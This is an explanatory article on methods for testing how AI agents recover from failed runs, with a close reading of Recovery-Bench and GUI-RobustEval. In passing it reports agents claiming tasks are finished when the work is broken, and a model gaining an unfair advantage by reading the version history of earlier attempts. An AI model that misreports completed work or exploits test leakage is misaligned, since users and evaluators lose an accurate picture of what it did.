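# Testing how AI agents recover from real failures: collecting failed runs, restoring them and continuing from the point of failure

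## What it means to test recovery from real failures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in an environment, such as running commands on a computer, and reading the results. Agents now work on tasks that take hundreds of steps, and they make mistakes along the way. An agent recovers when it completes the task despite a mistake. Researchers can test this ability directly by collecting real failed attempts, restoring the environment to its state at the point of failure, and letting an agent continue from there.

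For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a web service write its logs to a new folder. At step 12, the agent overwrites the service's configuration file with one that contains only the log setting, which deletes the database address. At step 15, the service crashes with a database error. The agent concludes that no database exists, writes code for a small replacement, gets the service to start, and reports at step 40 that it has finished. The logs go to the right folder, but the service no longer shows any of its users' data.

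The harness is the program around the model. It passes observations to the model, runs the model's actions and limits the number of steps or the time. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A run is one attempt at a task, and a verifier is the test that decides whether the run completed the task. Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a machine), a suite of tests and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes. The tests check the state of the machine, not the agent's own report. A verifier for the web service would request a known user's record, get nothing back, and mark the run as failed.

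### Why fresh runs do not measure recovery

A fresh run starts from the task's clean initial state. Anthropic recommends this for every attempt because files left over from one run can spoil the next or give it an unfair advantage. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier attempts. Starting clean makes sense for testing whether an agent can do a task, but it also means that no run begins in an environment where something has already gone wrong.

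Agents still make mistakes in fresh runs, so recovery does contribute to the score, but the score merges it with the ability to avoid mistakes. *Prefix Executability* (2026) separates the two on a test of tool calls. In one setting, only 10 of 200 runs contained no invalid step, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded too:

$$\frac{10}{200} + \frac{190}{200}\times\frac{138}{190} = 0.74$$

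An agent would also score 74% if it made no invalid steps in 148 runs and never recovered from those it made in the other 52. A different agent design in the same study made invalid steps in only 12, 7 and 25 runs, depending on the model, and recovered in none of them. With so few cases, its recovery rate is very uncertain. The fewer mistakes an agent makes, the less we can learn from ordinary runs about how it recovers. Many of the invalid steps may also be mild mistakes. If the environment rejects a call because an identifier is missing, the agent can look the identifier up and try again, but trying again doesn't restore a file it has overwritten.

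In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a bad starting state lowers an agent's success rate. They took runs in which one model had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed, and gave the resulting state to five other models. Each received the original request, with no hint that an earlier attempt had failed. The tests, harness and budget were also the same as in a fresh run. The success rates on 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, were as follows.

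| Agent | Fresh run (%) | From the failed work (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 |

The ranking of the models also changes. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points in fresh runs but trails it by 15.2 when both continue from failed work. On one task, Gemini-3.8-Flash reviewed the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which the same model had passed in its fresh run. Depending on the model, 58.9% to 88.2% of unsuccessful attempts likewise ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started over, although every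 agent could have.

The size of the loss is specific to this kind of failure, though. The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so the work looked finished. A service crashing on start-up would have made it obvious that something was wrong.

### The procedure

Testing recovery begins with collecting failed runs. A source model attempts many tasks, the verifier marks the failures, and the experimenter keeps the full record of each one. Some failures are not caused by the agent, so Li and colleagues dropped runs that ended because a container crashed or the network was unavailable. Two reviewers also checked that the hidden tests matched the request, since an agent can fail because a test checks for something that was never requested. This left 198 states from 111 tasks. Any such filter also affects the result, because it determines which kinds of failure the agents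 face.

The experimenter then chooses the point of takeover. In the example, the new run could start right after step 12, when nothing has crashed yet; after step 15, with the database error on the screen; or after step 40, from a service that seems to work. Step 12 is the error step, the action that first put the task off course. The error depth is the number of steps from there to the takeover, so these three choices have depths of 0, 3 and 28. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the cause of a failure, here the overwritten file, from its symptom, the crash. An experimenter who mistakes the crash for the cause and rewinds to just before it will start the new run on a machine where the configuration has already been overwritten.

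The next step is to restore the state. If the harness saved a snapshot, a complete copy of the environment at that moment, the experimenter can load it. Otherwise they use action replay, which means resetting the environment and executing the recorded actions again. Li and colleagues rebuilt the DeepSWE states by applying the saved code changes to the original repository. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the recorded commands in a new container and then saved the resulting machine. They also ran the verifier on every rebuilt state to confirm that it still failed.

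Finally, the experimenter samples several continuations, which are new runs from the restored state, and the verifier scores them. More than one is needed because a model's output varies between samples. Each continuation needs its own copy of the state, or the first would repair or damage it for the rest. Shen and colleagues give the agent the recorded messages with no added instructions, so that the old run appears to the agent to resume. Telling the agent that the earlier attempt failed would remove part of the task, because the agent would no longer have to notice the failure itself.

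### What has to be restored

In a command-line task, the state of the environment includes files, installed software, settings and running processes. Processes are easy to forget. Suppose a copy of the web service started before step 12 and is still running. It read the old configuration at start-up and still holds the database address in memory, where an attentive agent could find it. An experimenter who copies only the files and restarts the service loses that address, and so tests recovery from a harder state than the one the failed run reached. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) treats this process state as a separate item, which includes open file handles and the position of the random number generator. For agents that work through a screen, *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hidden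 configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical, so matching screenshots do not prove that two states match.

The model's context, the text it reads before each action, needs restoring too. It holds the history of the run, including the commands, their output and the model's reasoning, which in this case contains the false belief that there is no database. An experimenter can pass on the full history, a summary or nothing, and the choice changes the result. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models in the middle of programming runs, keeping the edited files in every condition and varying only the history. When a stronger model took over from a cheaper one with the full history, it solved 69.2% of the tasks for a pair of Claude models and 67.5% for a pair of GPT models. With the same files and no history, it solved 72.4% and 79.7%.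 When a cheaper model took over from a stronger one, removing the history lowered the share of tasks solved from 65.6% to 60.9% for Claude and from 81.0% to 75.4% for GPT. These handoffs happened at preset points, whether or not the run was going badly, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be after a failure, but they do show that files and history can have opposite effects.

### Natural failures, injected errors, and whose failure it is

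A natural failure arises from an agent's own actions in an ordinary run. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the mistakes behind such failures "policy-induced errors", such as misreading the screen or pursuing a wrong subgoal. An injected error is one that the experimenter puts into a run on purpose, for example with a script that deletes the database line from the configuration file. With injection, the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and when it went wrong, and can give every model the same error. But injection doesn't show whether any agent would have made that error, or would have gone on to build a replacement database on top of it.

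A natural failure is the recovering model's own if that model produced it, and inherited if another model did. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), the agent company Letta gives a weak model's failed runs to stronger models. Bu and colleagues drew their cases from the runs of 12 agents, so a given model mostly faces other agents' mistakes. Li and colleagues used predecessors from the same families as some of the models they tested, but never the same model. Shen and colleagues instead let each agent resume its own failed runs.

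The difference matters because a model's failures reflect gaps in its knowledge. Suppose one model overwrites the configuration file on the false assumption that the service merges new settings with old ones. When it resumes from the failure, it still makes that assumption. A second model with better knowledge may detect the problem at once, but its success then shows that it has better knowledge of configuration files, not whether it catches its own mistakes. Continuing another model's run can also make recovery harder, since the second model has to work out what the first was trying to do.

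Models also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from an outside source. The models then explicitly corrected these claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often, a significant rise in 10 of 12 settings. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer.

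Both studies used text problems with no environment to clean up, so the figures may not carry over to agents. A further result from Tsui suggests that the label only partly explains why models miss their own mistakes. When mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected were attributed to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest under any label, which is a good reason to keep a model's own failures separate from injected ones. Labels also complicate inherited failures, because a harness that replays another model's history as the recovering model's earlier turns presents the other model's mistake as the recovering model's own.

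### The recovery rate and what to compare it with

For $n$ failure states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the recovery rate is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i)$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the chance that a continuation from state $s_i$ completes the task. This chance depends on the recovering model, the harness, the history it receives and the remaining budget. Shen and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for a run with a budget of $B$ steps: $V(h_t)$ is the probability of success from the history $h_t$ after step $t$, with $B-t$ steps left. It can be well above zero even though the recorded run failed, because that run was only one draw.

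The experimenter estimates each $V(s_i)$ by the share of continuations that succeed. If 8 of 10 succeed from the broken web service and 0 of 10 from another failure, the recovery rate is their average, 40%. Averaging over states gives each state equal weight, however many continuations it has. Li and colleagues average within each task first and then across tasks, so a task that supplied three states counts the same as a task that supplied one.

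The results have to include each method's success rate, not just a ranking of methods. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two recovery methods with success chances of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two with 0.2 and 0.1. A reader who sees only which method won therefore cannot tell whether recovery usually works or usually fails.

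Even the recovery rate is hard to interpret alone, because a figure of 40% could reflect damaging mistakes or just hard tasks, on which agents fail more often. The simplest comparison is with fresh runs on the same task by the same model. If fresh runs succeed 45% of the time, the failure state has reduced the chance of success only slightly, whereas a fresh-run rate of 90% would indicate a large reduction. Li and colleagues gave continuations as much budget as fresh runs, while Shen and colleagues gave them only what the failed run had left. To make the comparison fair, Shen and colleagues define $R(x,b)$ as the chance that a fresh run of task $x$ succeeds within $b$ steps. When $R(x,B-t)$ exceeds $V(h_t)$, the agent is more likely to succeed by abandoning the work and starting again. Ganz and colleagues found such a case in their Claude pair. Continuing the cheaper model's run with its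 full history solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each, while starting the stronger model afresh solved 79.2% at $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned work.

A continuation without repair can also serve as a control when testing whether a remedy, such as a hint, a corrected file or an undo function, helps. The experimenter continues from the same failure state with and without the remedy. Without this control, the experimenter would credit the remedy with successes that the agent would have reached simply by continuing. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives two agents identical copies of a failed run's context and workspace. Both agents learn that the run ended in repeated failure, but only one may return to an earlier step.

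The remaining comparison is with a restart from an earlier step. The experimenter returns both the environment and the history to a point before the error, such as the end of step 11, and keeps the sound work up to there. Bang and colleagues found that, on desktop tasks a model had failed, restarting from a step inside the failed run worked better than a complete reset, most clearly when the model had few attempts. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time from step 11 and 40% from the failure state, and both sets of runs have enough budget to finish, the 45-point difference is due to the overwritten file and everything built on it. Because the task, the model and the first eleven steps are the same in both sets, this comparison isolates the damage more closely than a fresh run does, but only if the experimenter has found the right step.

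## Recovery-Bench: a weak model's failed runs handed to stronger models

In Recovery-Bench, the new agent takes over at the end of the failed run, so nobody has to find the step where the run went wrong. Letta released the test in August 2025 and concluded from it that recovery is a different ability from solving tasks on a clean machine.

### How Letta built it

Letta had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, starting from a clean environment, and kept only the failed runs. Five other models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then tried to complete the same tasks, starting in the environment that a failed run had left.

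A weak source model is practical because it fails often, costs little to run, and fails many tasks that stronger models can solve. The drawback is that none of the five models is tested on recovering from its own mistakes.

Because the new agent takes over only at the end of a failed run, its starting state also varies widely between runs. In the web service example, it would start after step 40, at an error depth of 28, but in another run the depth could be 2 or 200. The final state may also contain several unrelated mistakes, along with partial work worth keeping. In later studies, the takeover happens earlier. *ReTerm* (2026) resumes Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs from mid-run failure states. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) hands over immediately after a chosen error, and only if an automatic screen finds no other unresolved error in the state.

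Some final states may be impossible to repair. If the overwritten file held the only copy of the database address, no agent can recover the users' data. Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix for each of their 129 states before they tested any model. They found and executed a fix for 57 states, proved from the environment's code that none exists for 15, and could not determine whether one exists for the other 57. Letta describes no such check, so the highest possible score on Recovery-Bench is unknown.

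### The August 2025 results

The five models completed an average of 26.3% of tasks on fresh runs and 11.2% when they continued from gpt-4o-mini's failed runs, a drop of 15.1 points (57%). Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest fresh score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery despite a fresh score of only 20.2%. o4-mini had the lowest fresh score, but Letta reports that it did significantly better than GPT-4.1 in recovery.

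The drop in score varied widely between models. GPT-5 had the highest recovery score, which must be at least the five-model average of 11.2%, so it lost at most 9 points. Claude 4 Sonnet came third and can have scored at most 18.7%, because otherwise the top three scores would add up to more than the total for all five models. It therefore lost at least 16 points.

These scores are for models from the summer of 2025. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard, the best model had reached 73.2% by June 2026, and the company stopped adding new models because the scores had saturated. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 3.0, which has harder tasks, and the best models complete about 34% of them. Letta's list of research posts up to June 2026 includes no newer version of Recovery-Bench or newer scores. Xu and colleagues reran 12 of its failures with GPT-5.6 models, but more than half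 of those runs broke the harness's protocol, so their low success rate can't serve as an updated score.

### How much of the 57% is due to the failures

The recovery runs can cover only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed. If the fresh average covers all tasks, it includes the easier ones that gpt-4o-mini solved, so the models would do worse in recovery even if the failed runs had left no damage. Letta does not specify in its announcement which tasks the fresh average covers, how many tasks there were or how many times the runs were repeated. It attributes the fresh scores to "the original Terminal-Bench setting", which suggests the whole benchmark.

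We can guess the number of runs from the percentages. The smallest number that can produce both 34.8% and 20.2% is 89, with 31 and 18 successes. The two averages also fit five models with 89 runs each, at 117 and 50 successes out of 445. This would mean that each model attempted each of 89 tasks once in the fresh runs and once in recovery. In that case, either gpt-4o-mini failed nearly all the tasks or Letta limited the fresh runs to the tasks gpt-4o-mini had failed. Either way, the 57% figure would need little correction. But the recovery average is weak evidence for this, because almost half of all percentages with one decimal place would fit 445 runs.

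Three weeks earlier, Letta (2025) had reported that its own agent scored 42.5% on Terminal-Bench with Claude 4 Sonnet, 7.7 points above the same model's fresh score in Recovery-Bench. Either a task set without the easy tasks or a different harness would produce such a gap, so this result does not settle the question.

It is possible to work out how much the choice of tasks could matter. Suppose the fresh average does cover all tasks, gpt-4o-mini solved a share $p$ of them, and the five stronger models solved every one of those too. This last assumption makes the correction as large as it can be. The fresh success rate on the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed is then

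$$\frac{0.263 - p}{1 - p}$$

If gpt-4o-mini solved 5% of the tasks, this comes to 22.4%, and the drop to 11.2% is 50% instead of 57%. If it solved 10%, the drop is 38%, and if it solved 17%, there is no drop. A share as high as 17% is unlikely, since o4-mini is a much stronger model and scored below 20.2%. The failed runs therefore probably did make the tasks harder, but the 57% figure depends on a detail that Letta left out.

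### Three amounts of context

Letta also varied how much of the record of the failed run the new agent receives.

| Condition | What the new agent gets | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | The altered machine, with no account of the earlier run | Against a fresh run: the effect of the altered machine |
| Environment and summary | The same machine and a summary of the earlier actions | Against environment only: the effect of knowing roughly what happened |
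| Environment and full history | The same machine and all of the earlier actions | Against the summary: the effect of the detail, and of the length and style that come with it |

All three conditions start from the same kind of failure on the same tasks, so the doubt about the fresh average does not affect comparisons among them. The altered machine alone lowered the scores significantly. Adding the summary lowered them further, and the full history gave the worst results.

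This is surprising, because the history can contain what the agent needs. Suppose the first agent printed a configuration file containing the database address before overwriting it. The address is then in the history and possibly nowhere else. An agent with the full history could copy it back, but an agent with only the environment may not realise there used to be a database.

Letta attributes the result to "context pollution", meaning whatever a failure leaves behind in the agent's working context, including wrong actions, misleading reasoning and the corrupted environment itself. Under this broad definition, all three conditions contain pollution, and saying that it causes the low scores is close to restating them. A narrower claim, that the mistakes in the record mislead the next agent, can be tested. In this version, the agent reads that no database exists, believes it, and keeps improving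 the replacement.

The length of the history cannot explain the whole drop in scores, because a short summary lowered them too. A long history does give the model more text to search and less room for its own work. But if length were the main problem, removing the history in the handoff experiments by Ganz and colleagues should have helped whichever model took over. It helped only when a stronger model took over from a cheaper one.

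Those experiments better fit another explanation, that a model does worse when it follows a weaker one, whether or not the weaker one has failed. Ganz and colleagues had not selected the runs for failure, yet the weaker model's history still did harm. Recovery-Bench always hands runs from a weak model to a stronger one. A model that reads dozens of gpt-4o-mini's commands may continue with the same plan and the same superficial checks, even when no single command is wrong.

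How the harness presents the history could also matter. If gpt-4o-mini's commands appear as the new model's own earlier turns, the new model may be less likely to treat them as mistaken, as Chen and colleagues and Tsui found for wrong claims in text problems. Because the new model takes over at the end of the run, the history may end with a statement that the task is finished, which could lead the new model to stop there.

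Separating these explanations would take further controls. One is to give the new agent an equally long history from a run that was going well. *ContinuityBench* comes close to this by interrupting ordinary runs, including runs on Terminal-Bench, at controlled points and resuming them with no history, with a summary, or with a summary and the full history. If the full history lowered success there too, errors in the record would not be needed to explain the effect. Another control would keep gpt-4o-mini's mistakes but rewrite its commands and comments in the new model's style. Recovery-Bench has neither control, so its results show that the record does harm but not which part is responsible.

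Dokme and colleagues partly explain why the record fails to help. They gave models increasing amounts of information about an inherited error: first nothing, then a notice that an earlier action was wrong, then its location, and finally guidance on how to repair it. On a set of scripted tool-use tasks, the notice and the location made almost no difference. With repair guidance, the models corrected errors that had a known fix in 70 of 228 runs, up from 10. An agent that could find the faulty command in a long history might therefore still not know how to fix it. This explains why the history would not help, but not why it would make things worse.

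The differences between the three conditions could also be due to chance. The percentages suggest that each condition had 445 runs, which would give an average near 11% a standard error of about 1.5 points. Two conditions would then have to differ by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and averages this low leave little room for two successive drops of that size. The order of the three conditions is therefore less certain than the gap between all of them and the fresh runs.

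### Is recovery a separate ability?

Letta takes the change in ranking as a sign that recovery is "an orthogonal capability", uncorrelated with problem-solving strength. The abstract of the workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, makes a more modest claim that is much easier to defend, that resilience to context pollution is "a distinct metric".

The average of 26.3% implies that GPT-5 came fourth of the five on fresh runs, so it rose from fourth place to first while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third. Given these and the other reported placings, the rank correlation between the two settings is at most 0.1. But five models are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated. Even a correlation would be hard to establish, because two random rankings of five models would match perfectly, or differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours, once in 24 times.

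The individual scores are uncertain too. With 89 runs per model, an average recovery score represents about ten completed tasks, so two or three tasks could change a model's rank. The shift between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 is larger: Claude led by 14.6 points on fresh runs but trailed in recovery, so it lost at least 14.6 points more than GPT-5. The standard error of this difference is roughly 8 points if the runs are independent. That would be suggestive if Letta had chosen the pair in advance, but this pair stood out among the ten that five models form, which makes a chance result more likely.

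GPT-5's fresh score may also have been unusually low, rather than its recovery score unusually high. According to the workshop abstract, GPT-5 "underperforms in our clean settings". In the same month, SWE-bench (2025) found it on par with Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing bugs in real software, using a different harness. If GPT-5 had also matched Claude on Letta's fresh runs, its first place in recovery would not have been surprising.

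The harness could explain the change in ranking, though, only if it hurt GPT-5 more on fresh runs than in recovery. That could happen if GPT-5 often got the required command format wrong and the old history gave it dozens of correct examples to copy. The environment-only condition would test this guess well because it provides no examples. If GPT-5 also came first there, the format could not be the reason.

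Other studies have found similar mismatches. In the experiment by Li and colleagues from the previous section, the rank correlation between fresh runs and continuations from failed work was −0.1, again across only five models. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) includes a larger comparison, of 13 reasoning models on text problems. It reports each model's average on standard benchmarks and its "recoverability", which measures how often the model gets back to a correct solution after misleading reasoning. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.2. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, recovered in 98.4% of cases with a benchmark average of 59.9. Qwen3-32B had the highest benchmark average, 81.0, and recovered in 71.8%. A strong benchmark score therefore does not guarantee recovery from bad reasoning from another source, although several of the models are closely related and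 none had an environment to repair.

Recovery should still have something to do with success on fresh runs, since it contributes to the fresh score. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* classified about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. The company concluded that recovering from errors, more than avoiding them, separates the runs that pass from those that fail. However, a language model classified the errors, and an error is likely to count as recovered simply because the run passed, so the conclusion partly follows from the method. Even so, an average of more than two errors per run suggests that recovery is a routine part of fresh runs. Much of it is probably easier than the recovery Recovery-Bench tests, because a mistyped command produces an error message, while a finished but wrong solution may not.

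An agent also has to solve the rest of the task after it repairs the damage. Dokme and colleagues scored repair and completion separately on customer-service tasks, using 18 errors with known fixes. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the errors but completed no recoveries. GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries. A complete recovery also requires the agent to follow the service policy and tell the customer about the error, so the gap reflects more than technical skill. Recovery-Bench reports only completed tasks, so Llama's ten corrections would not count towards its score.

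A training experiment offers more direct evidence than any ranking. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries from failed computer-use runs, and another on the same amount of text from ordinary successful runs in the same workflows. On the base model's own failures, the recovery score rose from 19.9% to 23.6% with the ordinary runs and to 35.2% with the recoveries, so practice at recovery teaches something that ordinary practice mostly does not. The copy trained on recoveries also did better from a clean start, completing 24.5% of tasks within three attempts, against 13.8% for the other copy. This second gain suggests that recovery and fresh performance are related abilities.

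## GUI-RobustEval: computer-use errors replayed at fixed distances from the mistake

In Recovery-Bench, the new agent may inherit one mistake or five, made 2 steps ago or 200. GUI-RobustEval controls both. Its 1,216 test cases isolate a single error, and the new agent takes over a fixed number of steps after it. Bu and colleagues, a team at Alibaba Cloud, presented the test set at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It tests agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. (GUI stands for graphical user interface.)

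### From failed runs to test cases

The failures come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, such as formatting a document or changing a browser setting. A script checks the result of each task. Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents, including OpenAI's o3, Doubao-1.5-Thinking and three versions of OpenCUA, an open family of computer-use models.

Human experts marked the error step of each failure and assigned one or more of 11 error types, since a single mistake can have several plausible causes. They also fixed any unrelated mistakes before the error step, so that all the earlier steps are correct.

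Agents record their reasoning and actions in different formats, so Bu and colleagues converted every step to a common one. Each converted step has a short summary of the action and a line of code for PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. At test time, the harness converts these steps into the new agent's usual format.

To rebuild a failure, the harness loads a snapshot of the machine and replays the recorded actions, including the corrections. People checked beforehand that the replay produced the intended state. The new agent receives the history and continues from that state, with a limit of 50 steps that includes the replayed ones. The reported scores are averages over three runs.

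Building the test set cost $400, including $300 for seven eight-hour days of human work. If one person did all of it, they had just over two minutes for each of the 1,500 runs, which is very little time to find an error step, correct earlier mistakes and check a replay. Bu and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or how often two of them chose the same error step.

### One case, step by step

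In one case, the user wants CPU statistics collected every second for 30 seconds with `sar`, a Linux monitoring command. The agent should save the output on the Desktop as `System_Resources_Report.txt`. The recorded run goes as follows:

1. The agent opens a terminal.
2. It types a command that checks whether the package containing `sar` is installed.
3. It presses Enter.
4. It types `sar -u -d 1 30 > System_Resources_Report.txt`.
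5. It presses Enter.

The `>` sends the output to a file. Because the agent gives only a file name, the file goes into the terminal's current folder. Bu and colleagues suggest that the agent assumed this was the Desktop, but it was the user's home folder. The file has the right name but is in the wrong folder, so the run fails. The experts labelled the mistake "incorrect parameter".

The first agent goes wrong at step 4, where it types a faulty command. An agent that takes over right after this step only has to edit the command, because it hasn't run yet. One step later, the file is in the home folder, and the agent has to move it or run the command again with the full path. If the first agent had gone on to print the file, seen 30 seconds of statistics and concluded that all was well, an agent taking over at that point would see output that looks right. Its main clue to the mistake would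 be the tilde in the prompt, which is how Ubuntu shows the home folder.

Error depth therefore measures how many actions the agent has taken since the mistake, not how much damage they have done. A single key press can turn a harmless line of text into a misplaced file, while the next few steps may change nothing on the machine and only make the mistake harder to notice.

### Does depth 0 include the error?

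GUI-RobustEval uses error depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5, but Bu and colleagues define depth 0 in two incompatible ways. When explaining how they built the test set, they say that the harness replays the correct steps, then the error step, then as many further steps as the depth specifies. At depth 0, the new agent would start right after the mistake, which is after step 4 in the `sar` case. But when describing the experiments, they define depth 0 as the "verified-correct prefix only", so the agent would start after step 3, before anything has gone wrong. The appendix repeats this second definition without resolving the conflict.

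A case in the conference slides by Bu and colleagues fits the error-free version better. The user wants Chrome to stop opening a particular website at start-up. The first agent has already chosen the correct setting, but it selects a different option at step 4 instead of stopping, then goes through unrelated settings until step 8. The new agent takes over at step 9, and the slide gives the depth as 5. Steps 4 to 8 are five wrong steps, so the depth appears to include the error step itself, and a depth of 0 would mean no wrong steps. This is only one case, and this reading depends on step 4 being the error step.

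The awareness scores, which measure how often an agent notices the error, give a weak reason to doubt that depth 0 is error-free. If it is, and the scores cover all four depths, a quarter of the cases contain no error to notice. Qwen3-VL-Plus's reported score of 65.4% would then mean that it noticed about 87% of the actual errors. That seems high, but Bu and colleagues may have left depth 0 out of this average.

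Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot inspect the cases. In May 2026, Bu and colleagues listed the test set as "in preparation" on their project page, and a follow-up study in October described the data as still unreleased.

If depth 0 is error-free, it serves as a control, and the difference between depth 0 and depth 5 measures the combined effect of the error and the steps that followed. If depth 0 already includes the error, the difference measures only the effect of delaying the takeover by five steps, not the effect of the error itself.

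### Success at each depth

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed after takeover. The last column gives their success rate on fresh runs of OSWorld with at least 50 steps, where Bu and colleagues report it. They trained the RoTS-32B model partly on examples of recovery.

| Agent | Depth 0 (%) | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 3 (%) | Depth 5 (%) | Fresh OSWorld runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
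| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | – |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7 | 30.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 28.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29.4 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 47.4 |

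Between depths 0 and 5, GPT 5.1's success rate falls by about half and Qwen3-VL-Plus's falls by 39%. Bu and colleagues report a 53% drop for OpenCUA-32B, but the drop calculated from their scores is 43%.

Depths 1 and 5 are safer to compare, because both include the error under either definition. From depth 1 to depth 5, the agents in the table lose between 21% (RoTS-32B) and 37% (OpenCUA-7B) of their success rate. These losses are fairly similar, even though success rates at depth 1 range from 15.6% to 46.1%.

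The step limit explains little of this. A later takeover leaves at most five fewer steps, and on fresh runs OpenCUA-32B lost only 4.4 points when its limit fell from 50 steps to 15. Bu and colleagues suggest instead that the machine's state moves further from the goal and that the longer history of wrong steps misleads the new agent. Their experiment cannot separate these two causes, because each additional step changes both the machine and the history. Letta's comparison addresses the effect of history more directly, because it varied the amount of context while the machine stayed the same.

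A later test set suggests that success does not always fall this quickly. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 2,250 states from longer desktop tasks, using a similar method but giving each agent its own failures. (The training experiment at the end of the previous section comes from the same study.) Depths run from 0 to 25, and depth 0 clearly includes the error. EvoCUA-32B fully completed 6.4% of tasks at depth 0, 6.1% at depth 5 and 2.3% at depth 25. The first five steps may have made so little difference because the runs average about 60 steps.

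There is less evidence for stronger models. GPT 5.5 scored 20.1% at depth 0, 25.5% at depth 20 and 18.9% at depth 25, but its failures supplied only 69 of the 2,250 states, or about 12 per depth, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The set of failures also changes with depth, because Hu and colleagues skip a depth if the original run ended too soon or the error had become obvious by then. As a result, the number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and the deepest states come only from mistakes that stayed hidden for a long time.

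The agents in GUI-RobustEval date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the newest models recover. More capable models do not always recover better, though. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most phone tasks of 11 models but had the lowest score for getting back on course after a deviation.

### Noticing an error and recovering from it

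GUI-RobustEval also measures error awareness, the share of cases in which the agent recognises the error as soon as it takes over. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, reads only the agent's first thought after takeover, so an agent that notices the error at a later step, or notices it but doesn't write that down, counts as unaware.

The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, is also one of the tested agents and has the highest awareness score. Bu and colleagues disclose that Alibaba developed it. They compared its judgements with human ratings on 200 samples from three agents and found agreement of 96% to 97%. Agreement was no lower for Qwen3-VL-Plus's own output, so there is no sign of bias in its favour.

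GPT 5.1 was tested in two setups. In one, it works alone, deciding what to do and giving the screen position of each click. In the other, it still decides what to do, but Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, finds the position. Awareness is almost the same, at 33.9% alone and 34.6% with Jedi. Success more than doubles with Jedi, from 23.4% to 55.8% at depth 0 and from 11.2% to 29.1% at depth 5.

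Jedi probably helps because GPT 5.1 alone often misses what it is trying to click, whether or not there is an error to repair. Bu and colleagues conclude instead that the combined agent turns a similar awareness of errors into more effective recovery. But if Jedi helped mainly with repairing errors, its relative advantage should grow as the errors get older and the repairs get longer. The advantage stays roughly constant, with GPT 5.1 alone achieving between 37% and 42% of the combined agent's success rate at every depth.

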